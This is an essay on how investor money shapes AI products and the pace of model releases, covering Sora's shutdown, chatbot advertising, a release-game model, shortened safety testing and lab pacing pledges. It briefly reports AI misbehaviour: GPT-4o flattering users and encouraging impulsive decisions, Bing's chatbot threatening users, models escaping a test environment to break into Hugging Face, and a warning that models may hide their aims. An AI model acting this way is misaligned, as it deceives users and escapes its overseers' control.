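Good ideas might also cause the boom rather than result from it. If the internet makes many risky companies possible at once, investors will fund more companies, and riskier ones, even if their attitudes stay the same. To deal with this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how pension funds and university endowments invest. These institutions often decide how much to put into private companies, then divide it between venture capital and buyout funds, which buy established businesses with borrowed money. When buyout funds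 raise a lot, venture funds tend to have more to spend too, for reasons that should have little to do with new inventions. Venture investment that followed a good period for buyout funds went to riskier and more inventive start-ups, and the effect was larger than in the simple comparison. The method would fail if the institutions had put more into both kinds of fund because they expected a wave of daring inventions, but that expectation would give them little reason to invest in buyouts of manufacturers that need better management.

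In an earlier theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest why plentiful money would change what investors choose. Suppose it costs $5 million to test a new idea that has a 10% chance of working. If it works, the company needs another $20 million and will then be worth $100 million. The test is worth 10% × (100 − 20) = $8 million, which is more than it costs. But if there is only a 50% chance that anyone will provide the $20 million, the test is worth $4 million, which is less than it costs. A safe start-up that costs $5 million, needs no further money and will be worth $6 million is therefore a better investment than the new idea in a slump, but a worse one in a boom, when later funding is assured. Investors can rationally take more risk in a boom because each can rely on the others to keep funding the company.

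In *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf later reviewed other research on how booms change which companies investors fund, regardless of the opportunities available. This is good evidence that speculative money affects which products exist. It partly supports the defenders of bubbles, since some of the extra products were more inventive, though patents are a poor measure of whether anybody benefited. The study also counts companies rather than dollars, and in the AI boom a few companies have received most of the money.

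### Where the AI money went

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and Elon Musk's xAI $20 billion. The total, about $172 billion, is slightly more than KPMG counted for the whole venture industry in the third quarter. The same labs also raised the largest rounds in 2025, including OpenAI's SoftBank deal and Anthropic's $13 billion round in September.

A boom that concentrates money in a few labs may produce fewer experiments than its size suggests. When 200 start-ups raise money, 200 sets of founders decide what to try, and one team's bad decision does not stop the others. A lab with $122 billion can also try many things, but its executives decide which projects get chips, and they can drop all the minor ones in the same week.

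Coding tools have been the most popular applications with investors. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, raised $900 million in June 2025 at a valuation of $9.9 billion, then $2.3 billion in November at $29.3 billion, well before its $60 billion sale. *Why Sora failed*, Asplund's 2026 analysis for the research firm Sacra, reports that OpenAI bid $3 billion for Windsurf, a rival coding tool. Investors have reason to like such tools, since programmers are expensive, can quickly check whether code runs, and will switch to new software without waiting for their employer's approval.

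Cursor began as a "wrapper", a thin product built on other companies' models. A wrapper is cheap to start because its maker need not train a model, so the maker can show investors fast growth within months. But the maker pays a lab every time a customer uses the product, and the lab may sell the same thing itself. Jasper, which used OpenAI's technology to write marketing copy, raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six weeks later, and by the next summer Jasper was cutting staff.

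Some thin products have lasted longer. Higgsfield sells creators tools for making and editing videos, largely with other companies' models. Asplund estimates its annual recurring revenue (a year's sales at the current subscription rate) at $300 million, several times the estimate for Runway, which trains its own video models. Thin products are risky businesses, but they are seldom daring technical experiments like those Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found in earlier booms.

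### The rise and fall of Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora, its video generator, in February 2024. It released a better version along with an app on 30 September 2025 (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Users could put their own faces into ten-second clips and scroll through clips other people had made. OpenAI hoped to start a social network with the app and compared the new model to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

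People soon lost interest in Sora. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* reports that the analytics firm Appfigures counted 3.2 million downloads in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. Daily users peaked at about a million and then fell to less than half that, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

Users spent $367,000 in OpenAI's Sora app in January, bringing the total to $1.4 million, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. These figures understate Sora's revenue, because most of it came from ChatGPT subscribers, whose plans included Sora. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of them would have cancelled without it.

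The Decoder cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sora cost about $1 million a day, while Asplund estimates that computing alone cost $15 million a day, or about $1.30 per ten-second clip. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day. A million users making all five of their free daily clips would have made only five million, so Asplund's total seems too high for the app alone, even at its peak. But $1.30 a clip would still make the product unsustainable, because a user making five clips a day would cost OpenAI about $195 a month, nearly ten times the price of a basic ChatGPT subscription.

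In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI told its staff it would shut Sora down, and the Disney deal collapsed before any money changed hands. The closure also ended a business version that OpenAI was testing with Disney, as Jin and Toonkel (2026) report in *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*. Disney had hoped to use the business version that spring for marketing and special effects.

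On the same day, OpenAI dropped its aim of having ChatGPT handle purchases, though ChatGPT would still help people browse for products, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. A week earlier, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told employees to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users. OpenAI was also merging ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its web browser into one "super app". It was negotiating with private equity firms to sell its business products to the companies they own, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Abandons Its Sora Video Platform to Focus on Super App*.

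### Investors, chips or customers

Many journalists attributed Sora's closure to OpenAI's preparations for an IPO. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had to be "ready to be a public company", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Enters Its Focus Era by Killing Sora*, a summary of a *Wired* article. Axios adds that closing Sora removed a source of lawsuits, since users had made unauthorised videos of public figures, and celebrities' estates had complained. A company going public has to describe such risks in its prospectus.

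But OpenAI was not short of investors. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that the company raised another $10 billion in the same week, taking its latest round above $120 billion. A loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, or 0.3% of that round. Closing Sora also cost OpenAI a $1 billion investment from Disney. Executives who cared only about raising money would have had reason to keep the app open longer.

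OpenAI could not quickly buy more chips, however much money it had. Staff had complained that Sora was a drag on computing resources, according to the newsletter of the business magazine Inc. They complained before the company announced Sora's closure, so the shortage was probably not just the excuse that companies like to give when a product fails. The newsletter also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying in December that taking computing power from researchers to make images for ChatGPT users was "sacrificing the future for the present". Futurism's *Slopped Out* describes how the company wanted chips for coding and business products based on its next model.

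The shortage forced OpenAI to drop something, and weak demand helps to explain why it dropped Sora. Asplund estimates that a ten-second clip takes about 40 minutes of a chip's time, so one chip running all month can make about 1,080 clips at a cost of roughly $1,400. That is enough for seven people making five clips a day, who would bring in $140 if each paid $20 a month. Friar has said that business customers often pay $2,000 or more a month for one AI agent, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of a June interview, so an agent could occupy a whole chip and still bring in more than it cost.

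People wanted AI video, but too few of them wanted Sora's. In March 2026 Kling, a Chinese video app, averaged 7.8 million monthly users to Sora's 4.7 million, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). Asplund thinks Sora lacked the editing tools that made video models useful to professionals, and that people preferred to watch AI videos on TikTok and Instagram, where their friends already were.

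Later events fit this explanation. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $50 billion by the end of September 2026, with sales to businesses growing fastest, according to *Sarah Friar*, a page of interview summaries on CEOInterviews.AI. OpenAI had evidently moved its chips to products that customers were buying. Investors would also have approved of that move, so its success doesn't show whether OpenAI had customers or investors in mind. The IPO probably affected the timing, and perhaps the decision to abandon video altogether when a smaller version for paying businesses was nearly ready.

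Investors had more influence at the start. Few companies that relied on sales revenue would have launched an app that gave away clips costing more than a dollar each in the hope that a social network would form. OpenAI could afford the experiment because investors had funded it. The experiment failed, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf would expect of many experiments in a boom.

Sora may yet return as a different product. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reports that Bill Peebles, Sora's former head, has founded a start-up with the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg to make video tools for filmmakers, and that the founders have been talking to investors. In October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora over to them, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*. The two sides had not settled terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get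 the model itself. A business too small to interest investors in a company worth $852 billion may still be large enough for those who fund start-ups.

OpenAI could close Sora and give its chips to Codex, but start-ups with one product do not have that flexibility. TechCrunch lists dropped and disappointing AI products in an "AI graveyard", which Wikitree, a Korean news site, summarised in November. The summary includes both Sora and Character.AI, which is known for chatbots that play fictional characters and has filed for bankruptcy.

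### Advertising in chatbots

A product that survives may still change when its maker needs revenue. In 2024 Altman called advertising a last resort for OpenAI, but in early 2026 the company began testing ads beside conversations in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT. It said the ads would not affect the chatbot's answers.

Most people who use a chatbot pay nothing for it. If five users in every hundred pay $20 a month and each user costs $3 a month to serve, the company takes in $100 and spends $300 a month for every hundred users. It could close the $200 gap by giving free users a worse model or fewer answers, or by showing them advertisements that earn about $2.10 a month from each.

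Investors' money probably delayed advertising in ChatGPT. It paid for three years without advertisements, during which hundreds of millions of people formed the habit of using ChatGPT, and some of them will find the habit hard to break. A chatbot maker with no investors would have needed advertisements sooner. Axios describes the advertising test as a way to impress potential investors rather than consumers, but television and search engines carry advertisements even without an investment bubble.

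Competition has also affected the timing. Fortune reported that OpenAI, worried about its rivals, declared a "code red" in late 2025 and spent eight weeks improving its models while postponing projects such as advertising. Companies seem to be more careful with users who might leave. Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, promised in February 2026 to keep its chatbot free of advertisements. The promise costs it little because it has fewer free users to pay for.

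Advertising is a risk for users because it gives a company reasons to want longer conversations and more questions about things to buy. The company can keep its promise not to let advertisers change the answers and still design the chatbot to steer people towards shopping. Google's founders once had a similar fear, that advertising would bias search engines.

### Tools that replace workers and tools that assist them

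In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that companies as a whole put too much effort into AI that takes over tasks from workers and too little into AI that creates new tasks for people. For example, a program that marks essays takes over a teacher's task, while one that shows how each pupil learns best lets the teacher take on more individual teaching.

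Tax is one reason an employer might buy software that costs more before tax than the worker it replaces. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, estimates that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of at least 25%, but equipment and software at only about 5%. Suppose a worker costs 100 before tax and a program that does the same job costs 115. If tax adds 25% to the worker's cost and 5% to the program's, the employer pays 125 for the worker and about 121 for the program. Buying the program saves the employer about 4, but the economy uses 15 more in resources to get the same work done. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology like this "so-so" because it can replace a worker but doesn't make anyone much richer.

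They also blame the outlook of the large technology companies, which do much of the world's AI research and have built their businesses on automation and small workforces. Engineers who admire those companies tend to work on the same problems. Teachers and nurses would benefit from better tools, but they rarely decide what to fund.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence comes from changes in the share of each American industry's income that goes to workers. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they estimated that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced the demand for labour by about 0.5% a year, and that new tasks added back about the same amount. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.7% a year and new tasks restored only half of that. They infer both effects from wages and output, so other changes, such as employers' growing power to hold down pay, could account for part of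 the gap. The data also end before generative AI.

None of this requires speculative investment, since the tax rates would be the same if every share were fairly priced. Investors could still strengthen the tendency, because employers worldwide spend far more on wages than on software, so a start-up that promises to capture some of that wage spending can claim a larger market. Doctorow's hospital that dismisses its radiologists illustrates this kind of promise. But neither Doctorow nor Acemoglu and Restrepo compare what investors pay for the two kinds of tool, and Cursor, which first became popular as an assistant to programmers, attracted money as easily as any product that promised to replace them.

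A common reply is that it is hard to tell in advance whether an AI tool will assist workers or replace them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents for *Generative AI at Work* (2023). An AI tool that suggested replies raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 14% on average, and by 34% for novices. Acemoglu and Restrepo want this kind of AI, and a company built it for profit. Yet an employer with a fixed number of calls could answer them with 12% fewer agents. The outcome depends partly on whether better service brings in more customers.

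Economists who expect new work to appear can also point to history. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2022) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo agree that new tasks used to keep pace with automation, but they dispute that this will continue without a change in incentives.

Customers may prefer automation whatever investors think. A study Anthropic published in September 2025 found that users handed over a task, rather than working through it with the AI, in about half of conversations with its chatbot. Among businesses that connected Anthropic's models to their own software, the share was 77%. This suggests that the customers who pay the most want AI to finish the job for them. Some of those tasks were small, such as writing a test for a piece of code, so the figure does not mean that 77% of uses replaced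 a worker.

OpenAI has changed direction to follow those customers. At $2,000 a month, an agent costs a hundred times as much as a basic ChatGPT subscription, and few employers would pay that for a helpful assistant. But $24,000 a year is less than most American employers pay for a full-time worker, so a supplier charging that much has to show that its agent can do a worker's job.

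## Does investor money hurry AI releases?

A lab loses sales each month it holds back a finished agent for testing. Testers use that time to look for ways the agent could help criminals, mislead users or do things its makers never intended. Critics of the boom suspect that investors push companies to cut the testing short. But rivals, customers and governments also affect release dates, so a hurried release does not show that investors caused it.

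### A release game

Suppose two companies have each finished a model and must choose between testing it for another month and releasing it now. If both test, each earns 10. If one releases now while the other tests, the first earns 14 and the other 4. If both release now, each earns 7. One company's earnings therefore look like this:

| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | 4 |
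| Company releases now | 14 | 7 |

If the rival tests, the company earns 14 by releasing and 10 by testing. If the rival releases, the company earns 7 by releasing and 4 by testing. The company earns more by releasing either way, and so does its rival, so both release and earn 7 each, although both would have earned 10 by testing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes lab leaders who thought the industry might soon have to slow down but that no lab could risk doing so alone.

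The outcome depends on how much a company gains by releasing first. If releasing first earns only 9, a company that expects its rival to test will test too, because it earns 10 when both test. But two companies that distrust each other will still rush, because a company whose rival releases without testing earns 7 by doing the same and 4 by testing. A company does better by testing only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will test. At exactly 75%, testing and releasing both earn 8.5 on average.

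Labs release models several times a year, so a company that rushes now can expect its rival to rush next time. With the original numbers, a company that rushes gains 4 once and then loses 3 in every later round, so one that expects many more rounds comes out behind by rushing. A start-up that must raise money within six months or close may not care about those later losses, so investors can hurry a company without mentioning a release date.

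### What investors add to the prize

Suppose being first to release a model is worth 9 to an AI company from customers alone. If investors also offer better terms to whichever company has the best model on sale, and those terms are worth 5, being first is worth 14. Two companies that could have trusted each other to test their models when the reward was 9 will now both rush to release them.

An IPO can also hurry releases. Analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* thought that listing first could be decisive, because investors might not want to buy into two huge AI share sales at once. A company trying to list first wants a strong new product on sale while investors are studying its accounts.

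Investors can also make rushing more expensive, since a listed company worth a trillion dollars has a great deal to lose from an accident. Suppose an untested model has a one in five chance of causing an accident that costs its maker 30. The average gain from releasing first falls from 14 to 8, and if both companies release, each earns 1 on average instead of 7. Testing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. But a company will count only the costs it expects to pay itself. If other people bear five-sixths of the damage, releasing first is worth 13 on average, and both companies rush again.

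If investors set the pace, testing should get shorter before funding rounds and share sales, even when no rival is about to launch anything. If rivals set it, releases should follow competitors' launches, including at companies that need no outside money. If customers influence it, companies should hurry the products people pay for and withdraw the ones they complain about. If governments influence it, release dates should move with official reviews and new laws. Several of these events often happen in the same month, which makes their effects hard to separate.

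### Two chatbots in one week

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. The next day Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, built on OpenAI's technology.

An advertisement for Bard misidentified the telescope that took the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Reporters noticed the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Google did not open Bard to the public until late March. Microsoft had let some people try the Bing chatbot immediately, and they soon published conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. In one long exchange, it urged a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife. Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft had limited conversations to five questions each.

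The fall in Alphabet's share price gave executives a reason to be more careful if investors were punishing a sloppy launch, but a reason to hurry if investors feared that Microsoft was about to take Google's search business. Fear of Microsoft better explains the size of the loss, because a wrong answer about a telescope could not have cost Google anything like $100 billion.

Neither Microsoft nor Google needed to raise money, and both had an ordinary commercial reason to move fast. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point it gained in the search advertising market would bring in about $2 billion in revenue. Competition for customers was therefore probably enough to explain the haste. That judgement could change if internal messages from January 2023 showed Google's executives worrying about the share price rather than about losing search users.

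### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to check its models for dangerous abilities, compared with the six months they had spent on GPT-4. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one tester called the haste "reckless" because the models were becoming more capable.

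Some of the most useful tests are slow. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers may first train it further on specialist data, as a determined criminal might. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done this only with older and weaker models. A former employee also criticised testing unfinished versions of a model that developers then kept changing.

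OpenAI answered that the unfinished versions were almost identical to the ones it released, and that automated tests had sped up the work. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling models with dangerous abilities. Automation can explain part of the drop from months to days, but not why OpenAI left out the slow tests, which need custom data and outside experts.

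OpenAI could not have rushed its new model, o3, to win the SoftBank money, because investors had already promised it. The timing still looks suspicious, because OpenAI had just announced the deal and may have been thinking of the next round. The newspaper's sources blamed competition from Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI was also raising money while it tested GPT-4, and announced $10 billion from Microsoft two months before that model came out. It had large investors both times, but far more rivals with comparable models when it released o3. Two cases are too few to be sure that competition was the cause. If every lab published how many days testers had with each model, researchers could compare those figures with the dates of funding rounds and rivals' launches.

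Later that month, on 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that went wrong for a different reason. The chatbot began to flatter people, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off". But OpenAI had asked them to judge tone and style, and it went ahead because the new version did well in trials with ordinary users.

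Customer reactions seem to have driven both the launch and the withdrawal of OpenAI's update. Customers liked the flattery in short trials but complained about it after longer use. Another month of the same tests might not have helped, since nobody was testing for flattery. The case would support the critics better if OpenAI had kept the update because it increased ChatGPT use.

### Anthropic drops a promise

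In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them. It made the change in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

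In the release game, a company rushes because it would otherwise lose money. Anthropic instead argued that everyone would be less safe if a careful company fell behind. This assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals and that its pausing would not persuade any of them to pause too. Outsiders can't easily check either assumption, and any lab can believe that it is the careful one.

Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same quarter, and investors may well prefer a company that has not promised to stop. Yet that month it also turned down business by refusing to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, because these would have included domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company that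 wanted above all to please investors would probably have agreed to the government's terms.

Competition with other labs explains this mixture better than pressure from investors does. Refusing a customer costs Anthropic revenue but does not make its models worse than OpenAI's, whereas a long pause in training would. If competition is the reason, Anthropic should be willing to restore its old promise once the other leading labs make the same one. If it refused then, its stated reason would look much weaker.

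### The Astra delay

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the best evidence against the simple claim that investors hurry releases. While preparing for an IPO, the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its powerful new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

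In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company admitted "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring a model also takes about 20% as much computing power as running it, and when chips are scarce, OpenAI could otherwise sell that capacity.

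According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with extra protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had never published a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much later than planned the release was.

OpenAI had to consider the government and its own researchers as well as its investors. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The Trump administration was working out how to review new models before release, and a White House official said OpenAI had told it about the delay voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, as arguing that more researchers would have left without a pause.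 Heidecke and several others who worked on safety had recently left. A lab can't build its next model without researchers, so they have some power over its pace, which the two-company game leaves out.

That month, days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need one as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing IPOs, so the share sales cannot explain the difference. Anthropic was not simply rushing, since in June it had released a safer version of Mythos, its model most capable of cyberattacks. Its product chief called that release "deliberately more conservative".

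A lab short of money would be a hard test for the critics' view. After its funding round in March, OpenAI could easily pay its bills through a two-week pause. A lab with three months of cash left might not have paused at all, and in that case the lack of new investment would have decided the matter.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that, as in the release game, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

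Senior people at the labs signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The labs did not sign as companies, although some reports say they did, but OpenAI published its own statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Employees give up nothing by signing a letter, and they often own shares that would lose value if their company alone slowed down. The letter is therefore good evidence that insiders feel the pressure, but it does little to show that their companies would resist it.

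An agreement that penalized early release could change the game. With a penalty of 5, being first would earn a company 9 instead of 14, and releasing alongside its rival would earn 2, which is less than the 4 from testing alone. Both companies would then test, provided that somebody could check whether they had. Lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California asked the labs for a similar agreement, jointly negotiated and verified by third parties, according to a press release from the California Senate.

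On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that labs had to slow the improvement of their models. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly backed him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But he said American labs could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, so the possible slowdown depends on Chinese labs' progress even if every American company keeps its word.

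Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Few heads of AI labs have said so plainly that public shareholders might get in the way of safety. But three weeks earlier, the Chinese news site Yicai had reported that OpenAI was planning to list in 2027, so Altman may have been giving a new reason for waiting when the company already planned to wait.

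### Investors, Washington and a lawsuit

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of chip companies fell 5.9% on the Monday, its largest one-day drop since 1 July (罗, 2026, *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车*). Chip and AI hardware companies around the world lost more than $500 billion in value. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 11% (樊, 2026, *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元*). The company had lost both a fast-moving industry and an early chance to sell OpenAI shares to the public.

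Shares in some of the biggest spenders rose that morning, including Alphabet by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by 1.4%. The analyst Gil Luria explained the split to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, by saying that if AI improves more slowly, these companies can stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already have.

Critics believe that executives keep building because investors would punish them for stopping. The rise in these shares is some evidence against that, but it is hard to interpret because oil was above $108 a barrel that day and investors expected higher interest rates. Investors were also imagining that all the companies would slow down together, which is the outcome worth 10 to each company in the game. They might react differently to one company that slowed down alone.

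Many people doubted the labs meant it. Luria pointed out that none had announced a halt to training. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American housing before 2008, thought large labs were using warnings to hold back smaller competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Two weeks later OpenAI did hold off on releasing a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

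The federal government mostly opposed slowing down. Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president, and that America could not slow down. Vice President Vance warned that companies asking for regulation might be offering a Trojan horse. House Speaker Mike Johnson supported some guardrails, and senators were negotiating a law that would make companies prove they had taken reasonable precautions. Unlike a company's own promise, a law would also bind its rivals.

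The pledges also worried some start-ups that build on the labs' models, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported.

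American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and a private pacing agreement would do that even if its purpose was safety. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever the court decides about these statements, the lawsuit gives companies another reason not to negotiate a deal that would let them all test for longer. Companies that obey a government rule are not conspiring, so a rule would be the safest way to slow down, but the White House does not want a slowdown.

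### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also warned that safety measures could let competitors get ahead and could slow its revenue growth.

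That delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes wait a month. But this was a fairly easy case, because a stolen model would hurt shareholders as much as the public. A month's delay to fix a problem that endangered only the public would be better evidence of restraint.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits with the public good. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these duties may conflict and lower the value of its shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that this status might lead some investors to pay less. The shares rose on their first day, but nobody can know how much investors would have paid for an ordinary company with the same business.

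Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its ability to measure whether models behave as intended may decline as the models learn to hide their aims. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus treats such harms only as possible costs to Anthropic, and wants a second document that counts the costs to everybody else. A company leaves out those costs when it decides whether to rush a release, and securities law does not make it publish them, because the law exists to protect the buyers of shares.

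Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Its core plan is to use its models to build better models, and it says it will lose to rivals if this fails. Amodei also signed the employees' letter, which calls for the world to be able to slow that process. The two positions are consistent, since a company can compete while wanting outside limits on the whole industry. But investors bought the shares expecting the company to keep competing, and they will lose money if those limits come early.

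### Who can delay a release

Anthropic's share structure gives outside shareholders very little power over release decisions, and they cannot vote out the people who delay a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and a single "Class F" share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, as Fortune reported in October.

The structure protects whoever is in charge, whether they want to wait or to hurry. Zuckerberg's voting control at Meta let him keep spending on virtual reality over many investors' objections, and he is now spending even faster on AI. Anthropic's founders say they care about safety, and they can act on that without asking shareholders, but they can also change their minds. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than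 for AI safety.

According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with a release. The board and the trust must also approve if Anthropic is relying heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals already create. A company in a race would find that argument the most tempting, so it makes sense to require extra approval there.

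Outside shareholders can sue to make the trust follow its own rules only if they have 10% of the relevant votes, held for a year and throughout the lawsuit. The public bought only about 7% of the company in the IPO, so even all those buyers together might fall short. The limits on shareholders therefore also block investors who want Anthropic to be more careful.

Voting rules do not remove all financial pressure, because staff who hold shares still want the price to rise and suppliers still want to be paid. Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. If Anthropic's computing commitments were spread evenly over ten years, 90 days would cost about $22 billion. Its cash at the time of the prospectus would cover that almost six times, without counting sales of its existing models. Investors' money could therefore give Anthropic time to test,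 if its founders chose to use it that way. Outsiders will learn more when Anthropic's testers ask for another month after the company has given the stock market a revenue forecast.
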